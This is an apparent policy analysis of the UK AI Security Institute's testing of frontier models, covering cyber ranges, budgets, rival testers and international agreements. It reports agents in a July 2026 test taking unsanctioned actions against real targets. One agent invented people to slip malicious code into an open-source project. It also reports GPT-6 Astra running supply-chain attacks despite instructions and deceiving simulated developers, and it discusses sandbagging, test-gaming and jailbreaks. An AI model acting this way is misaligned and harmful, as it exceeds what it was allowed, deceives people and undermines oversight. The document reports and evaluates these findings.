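Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published on the same day, gives a similar account. Government testers found flaws in the company's defences, and Anthropic patched several. One finding led it to redesign the defences to deal with a whole class of weakness. But Anthropic discusses the British and American findings together, so outsiders cannot tell how many of these changes AISI prompted.

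Both companies benefit from showing that they welcome scrutiny, but the specific changes they describe are the best evidence that British testing affects the models people use. It is harder to say what would have happened without AISI, because OpenAI's safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, which might have found some of the same faults. AISI also had advantages that no criminal would have, such as details of how the safeguards worked and an exemption from bans. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the faults would have been much harder for an ordinary attacker to find.

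### Claude Mythos and the simulated network

In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a network of computers built for practice attacks) that imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from finding out what is there to gaining full control, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

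AISI tested a newer version of Mythos in May, and it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Shah. The earlier version had succeeded in 3 of 10, but with samples this small, two equally capable models with nine successes between them would differ by at least that much about 37 per cent of the time. A second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system, provides better evidence of progress. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had meanwhile completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*), so Anthropic was no longer the only company with a model that could do it.

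AISI concluded from these results only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The April range had no defenders watching and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so the results do not show that Mythos could break into a well-run bank.

The test had no obvious effect on Mythos. It measured an ability, so there was no fault for Anthropic to fix. Before AISI published anything, Anthropic had also decided to keep the model from the public. AISI may have shared early results with the company, but there is no public evidence that they influenced the decision.

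The results mattered more to people who had to decide how worried to be. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* says that governments thought they needed independent verification. AISI could provide it because it had been running the same kinds of cyber test since 2023 and could compare Mythos with earlier models. AISI also advised organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep proper logs. This was ordinary advice, but AISI now had evidence that neglecting it was becoming more dangerous.

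### Foreign interest and the American vetting plans

In the months after the Mythos test, AISI announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart on 25 May and a joint statement by Britain and Germany on 30 June. It had already announced partnerships with France, the United States and Canada by May 2024, so it evidently did not need an alarming result to attract partners. The timing of the later announcements suggests, however, that Mythos helped.

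There is only weak evidence for the more important claim that Washington copied Britain. The vetting plans that the New York Times reported in May did resemble the British approach, but American government testers had been examining models before release since 2024, sometimes alongside AISI. The administration could have extended what its own centre was already doing. Mythos had also given both governments the same reason to look harder at new models.

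*AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a LabourList opinion piece, says that the American centre and the Chinese AI Safety Network were both modelled on AISI. This is plausible because Britain set up its institute first, but the writer was urging Britain to lead talks on banning superintelligence and so had a reason to emphasise British influence. The piece also appeared about five months before the report of the vetting plans, so it cannot show where those plans came from. If Washington did borrow the idea, it changed an important detail by giving itself access before AISI.

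### The test that reached real targets

In July 2026 AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times, using seven models, to compare an existing range with a new one. It switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and let the agents use the internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. They then found that some agents had acted against real people and organisations.

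AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

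| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went beyond the test in about a fifth of its runs, but this rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts an earlier one had left online, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, AISI had also set up the task incorrectly, and the agent believed it could not succeed without going out of bounds. Other agents misbehaved even with the right instructions.

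The most immediate changes were to how people test models. AISI said it would stop granting internet access by default and would introduce monitoring that could block an agent during a test. On 1 October it published a post on its progress and the work still to do. OpenAI learned of the incident on 3 August, according to OpenAI (2026), and promised the next day to review how it handles testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. Anthropic planned to study the Mythos 5 transcripts. It had paused external cyber tests on 23 July, two days before AISI's agents started to misbehave, so this incident cannot have been the original reason for the pause.

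AISI's standing suffered somewhat. Shepparton News wrote that the episode underscored the "lax state of safeguards" around the testing of agents. Out-Law reported that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' products. AISI's own criticism was more serious. It admitted that it had not reconsidered the risks of internet access quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, because it had not been clear that models needed such instructions. Developers lend AISI versions of their models that they would never sell, and they have to trust AISI to contain those models.

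Other testers had made similar mistakes. Irregular, a private security firm that tests models for OpenAI, disclosed that a misconfiguration had let models reach the internet during its tests, and one of them broke into a real website. AISI discovered its own problem, ended the runs within an hour of the alert, published an account about a week later and arranged for METR to review the incident. That is a respectable response from a testing laboratory, but an institute that hopes to write the standards for other laboratories will have to do better than they do. Months later, AISI made a different kind of setup error. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI ran its next major cyber test with the internet off but gave the models a better starting position than it had intended.

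After the July incident, OpenAI continued to give AISI new models before release. The White House official who defended the September request to withhold models did not mention the incident. But anyone who wants to keep AISI away from a dangerous model now has a better argument.

### GPT-6 Astra and the simulated supply chain

AISI used lessons from earlier incidents to design a safer test, in which the people, the software projects and the internet were all simulated. It wanted to see whether a model given a cyber task would go outside the task's scope and attempt a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on.

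GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created false identities, deceived the simulated developers and argued against accurate security reviews. It still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

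Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company that relies on an agent to ask before doing something risky would therefore need to make sure that a person answers.

The main limitation is that Astra may have noticed that its surroundings were simulated. It might have behaved worse because nobody could be hurt, or better because it suspected it was being watched. Help Net Security reports that AISI's review of the transcripts suggests the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. AISI had also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such behaviour, so the figures do not describe the product customers can buy.

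OpenAI's own tests were more reassuring. In its safety overview, OpenAI said that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results could be right, since a model can improve on average while getting worse in one demanding situation. Finding such situations is a good use for an outside tester, particularly one that has already seen a model fail that way.

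It is unclear whether OpenAI changed Astra in response. AISI tested the model before its release on 3 September, the date of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and published its results on 28 September. OpenAI could have acted on the results privately before then, but there is no account of specific repairs like the one it gave for GPT-5. OpenAI did apply stricter safeguards when it treated Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber security, but it said its own investigation had led to that decision, after the model built a working attack on a web browser and found ways to take over a hardened operating system.

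### Looking for a delayed release

GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest case to a British finding stopping a model's release. News that OpenAI had shelved the model broke on the day AISI published its results for GPT-6 Astra. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* says that OpenAI suspended the launch because of the same behaviour AISI had found. However, Reuters attributed the decision to OpenAI's internal tests, in which the new model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. AISI's published results were also for the earlier model. OpenAI may have learned from them what to look for in the next one, but neither organisation appears to have said so.

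The other tests provide even less evidence of a delay. Anthropic had already decided to hold back Mythos when AISI's results came out. OpenAI says it did not tie the 2025 safeguard work to any particular launch, and it released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 while that work was under way. It also released GPT-6.2 Astra within days of AISI's test.

There is no publicly known case of a developer delaying a launch because of AISI's findings, but a developer could postpone one by a few days to fix a fault without telling the public. However, ministers who want to show that AISI is worth its budget would have good reason to publicise such a delay. Successful repairs may also make delays less likely, since a company that can fix a fault before the planned launch date has no reason to move it. The important case would be a danger that the company could not fix in time, and there is no public example of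 AISI's advice prevailing in that situation.

### The letter to MPs

AISI reached its largest political audience on 30 November, when Andy Burnham quoted its letter to a parliamentary committee. AISI wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months" because companies increasingly use AI to develop their next models. It also said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times.

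AISI could support part of this warning with its own measurements. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and progress was even faster among the strongest models released since then. Task length would nearly triple in a year at the older rate, but grow more than fivefold if it doubled every five months.

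But a model that can carry out a long cyberattack may not be close to designing its own successor. The letter relied partly on the developers' own data to judge how close models are to doing that, so Britain's tester was less independent than usual on this question.

Burnham had already proposed an international agreement in September, but the letter gave him a stronger case for urgency, backed by the authority of a scientific body. He also had other reasons to speak out that week. He told MPs that AI had assisted a cyberattack that forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. AI would probably have dominated the hearing even without the letter.

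TRT Haber reports that Burnham had also seen the results of AISI's latest cyber test, "Zero Energy", before he spoke. AISI published them the next day, and the National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). British businesses could act on that advice immediately, without waiting for Burnham to persuade the rest of the G20 to negotiate.

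## Whether others can replace British testing and whether Britain can sustain it

OpenAI and Anthropic have used British findings to fix their safeguards, but they can also get help elsewhere. The better the alternatives become, the less a developer loses by denying AISI access. AISI must also keep its tests useful as models improve quickly, so it could lose influence even if no rival surpassed it.

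### The American centre

AISI's closest rival is the American government's testing centre, which became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In May 2026 the centre announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continue on updated terms (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The centre therefore has agreements with xAI and all four companies that work with AISI.

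Developers often give the American centre models with reduced safeguards or none, as they do with AISI. The centre can also test in classified settings and draw on experts from other agencies, so AISI is not the only tester with access to government secrets. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. CEPA credits AISI with evaluating more than 30 models, but the American figure may include several evaluations of the same model, so the two figures do not show which body has done more.

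In July 2025 the centre's staff found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a customer's behalf. The product's other protections at first seemed to make the flaws useless to an attacker, but the testers then combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent itself. OpenAI said the combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have used it to take control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. AISI was testing OpenAI's biological safeguards that summer, so OpenAI had a use for both teams.

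The centre has a budget of $10m a year, much less than AISI's, and no permanent head. In April its new director, Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, reportedly lost the job after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre has also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why, according to the Associated Press. A developer that wants private advice about faults in its systems may not mind, but foreign governments and customers cannot use results they don't see. AISI, by comparison, published seven blog posts between 28 September and 26 October.

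The White House is also taking closer control of the centre. In October it planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to work under Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Cairncross's office reportedly made the September request to withhold models from AISI, so he would supervise the American testers while also influencing when the British ones got access to models. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

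AISI benefits from these weaknesses, but the United States could fix most of them. Congress could match AISI's budget for about $78m more a year, and OpenAI has already asked policymakers to give the centre more money. A better American tester would reduce what Britain could ask for.

### Private and embedded evaluators

Private firms already do some of the same work. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges, the top category. The difficulty labels are evidently rough, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the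 medium ones. Still, OpenAI could have learned from Irregular alone that Astra was much better at hacking than its predecessor.

In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without waiting for AISI's final verdict. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem. AISI could not properly check the final version, but OpenAI said its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that it blocked every verified serious jailbreak. OpenAI could therefore use other testers to approve the fix for a flaw that AISI had found.

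METR measures how long a task a model can complete alone, while Apollo Research focuses on deception. AISI uses some of METR's data in its research and asked METR to review its July incident, so these organisations are partners as well as competitors.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed outside evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the commitment in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI. An embedded evaluator could examine models that a company uses in-house and never releases, which AISI's pre-release tests would miss. OpenAI's November agreements with METR, Apollo and two other firms look like a step in this direction. But the companies can limit these evaluators' access or stop using them, as the Associated Press points out. Dismissing a private firm would also cause less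 diplomatic trouble than shutting out the British government.

The voluntary White House accord, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, provides for outside auditors, though the details are unsettled. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, the vice chair of Trump's AI task force, suggested in October that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to check compliance and enforce the law. The auditors would probably spend more time checking a company's procedures than measuring what its models can do. But if American officials and customers treated a clean audit as sufficient, they would have less interest in a British test.

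### What AISI offers that the others do not

| Tester | Resources | Access | Publication | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66m a year; more than 100 technical staff | Voluntary agreements with four developers | Regular | Part of the British government |
| American centre | $10m a year; no permanent head | Agreements with five developers | Halted | Part of the US government, with growing White House control |
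| Irregular, METR and Apollo | Private | Each developer decides | Varies by project | Outside government, but developers can drop them |
| Embedded evaluators | Private | Potentially the deepest, including in-house models | Depends on their agreements | They work inside the companies they check |

Unlike the others, AISI combines a large technical staff, help from intelligence agencies and results going back to 2023 with the ability to publish an unwelcome finding about an American model without being part of the American government or working for the developer. Mint's *AI oversight* calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing frontier AI and says the British government gave it £240m in 2025, enough for more than three and a half years at its present annual budget.

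This independence matters most to foreign governments, but the developers and the White House decide whether AISI gets to see the models. They can get much of the technical information from American testers.

### "Zero Energy"

AISI also needs tests that the newest models do not pass. It spent five months building its hardest cyber test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it (Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). A model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to an AISI passage quoted by The Jakarta Post.

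AISI built the range with the American security company SpecterOps. The range imitates a firm doing sensitive research, with separate parts for ordinary business, management and research. A model starts on a computer connected to the network but has no passwords. To succeed, it must obtain the scrambled password for the research network's main administrator account, which would give it control of that network. Unlike earlier ranges, this one has no planted route to the goal. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

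GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security reported that the two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

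The result does not show that the models would have compromised Zero Energy if AISI had set it up correctly. A router error let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking in. AISI had also switched off an important Windows password protection because it did not work well in the simulation, and the simulation had no human defenders. AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and test models from both outside and inside it, according to Mathur.

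Zero Energy is still useful for testing other companies' models, but it can no longer rank the two Astra models by success rate, because neither failed a completed attempt. They still differ in time and cost. The problem extends well beyond hacking. METR (2026) observes that many tests based on human abilities stop being useful once models become very good.

Models also improve while AISI is building a test. AISI has estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, models could handle tasks about twice as long after five months of work on a test, so a test that was only slightly too hard for the best model at the start would probably be too easy when finished. Newcomers can skip old tests that the best models already pass, so they have less to catch up on. AISI's lead therefore depends mainly on how quickly its staff can build new tests.

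### Computing budgets and the cost of a fair test

A test can also make a model look less capable than it is. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and testers usually limit how many a model may use. A higher limit lets the model plan for longer, check its work and recover from mistakes, or make several fresh attempts. A failure under a low limit may only mean that the model ran out of tokens.

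In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, researchers raised the token limit on short cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million. At the lower limit, the best models had an 80 per cent chance of completing a task that would take a skilled human two hours. At the higher limit, they had the same chance of completing a 14-hour task. About 8 per cent of the tasks in the suite needed at least 10 million tokens before any model solved them. With a limit below 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, the 20-hour network attack that Mythos later finished.

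Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a low limit also understates progress. Among models released over the past year, progress looked about 60 per cent faster with the higher limit. Extra tokens did not help on a set of healthcare questions, where every model stopped improving within its usual limit. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own answer, for instance by running the code it has written.

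AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a collaboration with Irregular, found that testers needed large token budgets to understand recent models. When AISI tested Mythos Preview, the model's performance was still improving as it reached the 100-million-token limit.

A fair test becomes more expensive as models take on longer work. AISI found that agents use thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute, millions on hour-long tasks and billions on week-long ones. AISI's cyber runs with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85 per 100 million tokens. At that rate, giving a model ten week-long tasks, with ten attempts at each and 5 billion tokens per attempt, would cost about $425,000. That is roughly half a per cent of AISI's annual budget but more than 4 per cent of the American centre's. Rising costs could therefore give AISI an advantage over smaller testers, though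 not over the developers' own staff, who have far more computing power.

AISI may find it harder to get enough testing time than enough money. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days. It could run several attempts at once, but extra computers would not make a single long attempt much faster. If a new test took ten times as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, one attempt would last nearly 18 days. Developers would then have to give AISI much longer with each model, and a company in a hurry to release one would have good reason to refuse. AISI is trying to predict the results of long runs from shorter ones, and has released a tool that stops a test once the result is clear enough.

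The companies could also supply free computing. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, up to £200m in credits for using their models. A similar offer would help AISI run bigger tests, but it would be another thing the developers could withdraw.

### Models that recognise a test

GPT-6 Astra may have noticed that its supply-chain test was a simulation, which makes its behaviour there a less reliable guide to what it would do elsewhere. In April 2026 AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name and one of its human operators, and reconstructed part of its research history.

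A model that recognises a test might also do badly on purpose, for example because it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions. Researchers call this sandbagging, and AISI ran an exercise in 2025 to compare ten ways of detecting it. Sandbagging is a bigger problem for reassuring results than for alarming ones, because a model that takes over a network in a test must have the ability to do so.

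Cheating can make a model's success on a test misleading. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model reaches the answer by a shortcut that exists only in the test, its score is weak evidence of what it could do to a real network. To check for this, testers have to read the record of the model's actions, and those records grow as the tests get longer. AISI has released a tool called Transect to make this easier, but somebody still has to judge what the model was doing.

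Training data and earlier versions of a model might show how it learned to recognise tests. The four private firms working with OpenAI can get both, so they could soon know more about this than AISI.

### Pay, recruitment and departures

AISI's technical team had just over 30 researchers by May 2024 and now has more than three times as many. Many of them evidently accept less than AI companies would pay because they value the work, the public purpose or the unusual access to models. If AISI lost that access, it would lose part of what attracts them.

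The government could afford to pay AISI's technical staff more. If 100 of them all earned the maximum of £145,000, their salaries would come to £14.5m a year, about 22 per cent of AISI's annual budget. Doubling those salaries would cost another £14.5m a year before pensions and taxes. The extra £120m from the Budget would cover that increase for about eight years. AISI still could not match the largest offers from industry, and ministers might find it hard to defend the doubled salaries to the rest of the civil service.

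The AI Security Institute's senior team changed considerably in 2026. In June the institute listed Adam Beaumont as interim director, Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist and Jade Leung as chief technology officer. Henry de Zoete has since taken charge and Irving has left. Leung became vice-chair in September and also began advising the government's AI Taskforce on security (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). Her appointment kept her experience in government, but the loss of a chief scientist is more serious because the institute's reputation depends on the quality of its research. The institute does not seem to publish how many of its other researchers leave each year, so it is difficult to say whether it has a wider problem keeping staff.

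AISI has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models it tests. These recruits know how developers work, which is hard to learn from outside. The companies can also hire them back, and they would bring knowledge of how the British tests work.

### What Britain could test without permission

If the developers shut AISI out again, its staff could buy ordinary access to released models. They would have to work with the safeguards switched on, and a developer could close their accounts for attacking the safeguards. The US government can also restrict sales to foreigners, as it did in June. Access to open-weight models is more dependable because nobody can take back parameters AISI has already downloaded.

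AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the scores of two Chinese open-weight models on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, with those of closed models. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI's range of 4 to 7 months comes from this result. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse, falling below Sonnet 4.5, which was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months, using models released between January and September 2025.

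The low token limit on the short tasks does not seem to explain the smaller gap. When AISI ran all 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, the open models still matched the same closed ones.

AISI measured how long open models took to reach a level that closed models had already passed, but this does not show how soon open models will reach the current level. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in April, and AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat them. In July, AISI and the American centre tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models. Peter Haigh, the deputy technology chief at the National Cyber Security Centre, nevertheless expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027, according to Help Net Security. He put the usual gap at 4 to 6 months.

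Even a short gap between closed and open models would leave AISI some way behind. If the length of cyber tasks that frontier models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, the best closed models could handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the open models AISI could study. AISI might not see behaviour like the original research in Zero Energy until months after closed models capable of it had gone on sale.

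Much of AISI's expertise would still stay current. Its staff could keep building networks, running agents and learning how to get the best performance from a model. They could also study an open model's internals in more detail than most developers allow with a closed model. Testing would also be cheap. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The results would help British organisations prepare for attackers, who can download the same models and remove any safeguards.

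AISI's skill at attacking safeguards would be harder to maintain, because the two open models offered almost no resistance. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks but complied when AISI asked again. The developer of a closed model may also monitor for misuse with separate software, employ staff to investigate warnings, and be able to ban accounts. AISI would have no comparable system to practise on, which would weaken the part of its work that has most clearly led developers to change their models. AISI's finding covers only cyber tasks, so the gap in biology or deception could be larger or smaller.

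Open-weight testing gives Britain little to bargain with, because other institutes can download the same models. It also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models. It could keep AISI's team together and busy if access to closed models were interrupted for several months, but in a longer interruption the people who know how to attack closed models might well leave for the companies that build them.

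## What the international network and the G20 presidency add

Other governments want British help with testing, and Washington would find it harder to stop AISI from teaching its methods than from receiving a model. Demand for that help could give Britain some influence of its own, which it could use in the network of government AI institutes it coordinates and in the G20, which it will chair in 2027.

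### The Network and its coordinator

The Network dates from November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. The Network was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Dropping the word "safety" probably makes membership easier for an American administration that dislikes safety rules.

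Members exchange methods and sometimes run tests together. Britain, Singapore and Japan led an exercise on AI agents, published in July 2025, that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says the exercise was meant to build better shared ways of testing agents. If two institutes run the same test on the same agent and get different scores, they can look for the cause in their instructions, tools or marking. This makes later tests more reliable, but it doesn't produce a verdict on a model that a government could act on.

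Britain became the Network's coordinator at the San Diego meeting. The government's announcement says only that Britain will help to shape the Network's work on measurement. A coordinator can normally suggest topics, organise meetings and edit drafts, and so influence what the group agrees. But the announcement gives Britain no power to make another member adopt a method, share a result or hand over a model. AISI writes of members "aligning" on best practice, so a member that disagrees can presumably decline to follow it.

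The United States is an active member too. Its testing centre hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026) wrote afterwards that the preliminary consensus there reflected many of the centre's efforts. NIST also promised the centre would keep advocating for American interests in the Network. If the United States objected to a British proposal, Britain could carry on with the other eight members, but without the country whose companies build most of the frontier models.

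### The guidance of July 2026

In April 2026 Liz Kendall said that Britain would publish best practice on evaluating AI models in July, according to ARY News. The guidance appeared on time, but as a joint document of the Network. Its completion coincided with a members' meeting in Seoul, which the AI Security Institute described on 23 July in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

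*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for independent evaluators, especially new ones, who run automated tests that others have built. It tells them to first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure, such as a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions, and then choose a test that measures it. They should check that the best models do not already score too highly for the test to distinguish between them, and consider whether a model might have seen the questions in training.

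An evaluator comparing two models should always mark their answers in the same way, but may prompt them differently if the aim is to find the most each model can do, because a prompt that works well for one may work badly for the other. When an AI model does the marking, the evaluator should check a sample of its marks against human judgements.

This is sensible advice, but it covers little of what makes AISI unusual. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how a model tends to behave, and trials of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise could not. It also doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. A country could follow all of the guidance and still need AISI, or somebody equally good, to find out whether a model's biological safeguards work, so AISI's rarest skills remain rare. But a rule about dangerous models would depend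 on the subjects the guidance omits, and Britain has not yet got its judgements on them into an international text. The Network plans to focus on agents next.

The document shows some British influence. It names Inspect and a Singaporean tool, Moonshot, as software that comes with many public tests installed. However, its most important source is an American publication, NIST's AI 800-2, which also guides its advice on designing a test. Although Britain coordinated the work, other testers could trace much of the content to the United States.

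Some members have published the guidance, but adoption is harder to find. The Australian government put up a page about it the next day, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), and Singapore's institute hosts the text on its website. Both governments belong to the Network, so their support is unsurprising. The Australian page presents the guidance as help for evaluators and does not require them to follow it. There is no public sign yet that any government has written it into a law or contract, which would move Britain up to the third step on the scale of governance seats.

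### Agreements with other institutes

Britain has also made agreements with individual countries. The table leaves out the American partnership.

| Partner | Date | What the two sides plan to do |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | May 2026 | Share information on frontier capabilities, research findings and testing practice; possibly exchange staff |
| Germany | June 2026 | Share testing practice, align research priorities and exchange expertise |
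| Canada | October 2026, renewing a 2024 agreement | Develop compatible standards; share sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels; explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests |

Britain's arrangement with Japan is looser. In the UK government's *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership*, the two countries say their institutes will deepen cooperation on the science of evaluation through the Network.

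Germany is the most interesting case because it was starting almost from nothing. Its National Security Council decided to set up a German institute on 8 June 2026 (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). The joint statement with Britain came 22 days later, when the Germans had presumably not yet settled on their methods or software. A new institute that trains its staff on British tools may keep using them for years.

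Germany was careful not to promise too much. Its digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that the cooperation reflected Germany's EU membership and the powers EU law gives the AI Office (German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*). German testers can learn from AISI, but the Commission enforces the European rules on general-purpose models. Soon afterwards, on 17 July, Germany also announced closer cooperation with France on AI safety and development (MLex, *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced*, 2026).

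On 30 November Burnham went further and offered to open AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. The press release from 10 Downing Street doesn't say which countries may apply, what they would get or who would pay. A generous version of this offer would soon strain AISI's staff. Lending two researchers to each of the Network's nine other members would take 18 people, about a sixth of a technical team of just over 100, at a time when models are outgrowing AISI's tests.

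### What Britain is free to share

AISI can share its own methods and software, and readily does. Its engineering playbook describes the layers of its testing platform so that other organisations can use them for "building their own AISI". American permission matters little here because the code is public and other governments already have it.

Sharing results is more complicated. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that findings from AISI's evaluations feed into its dealings with international counterparts. AISI can use published results this way, but an unpublished result may include details of a developer's safeguards. The practical terms of AISI's agreements do not seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether it needs the developer's consent before sharing such a result with, say, the Canadian government.

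AISI would have its own reasons to withhold some information. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), the Canadian institute asks evaluators to share enough for others to understand and trust their results. But according to AISI's summary, it also recommends withholding sensitive material such as biological and cyber test data and the details of successful attacks on safeguards. Publishing these could help criminals, and models might learn the answers in training. AISI could share this material privately with a close ally, which is presumably one use for the Five Eyes channels in the Canadian agreement, but Germany and Japan are outside that alliance.

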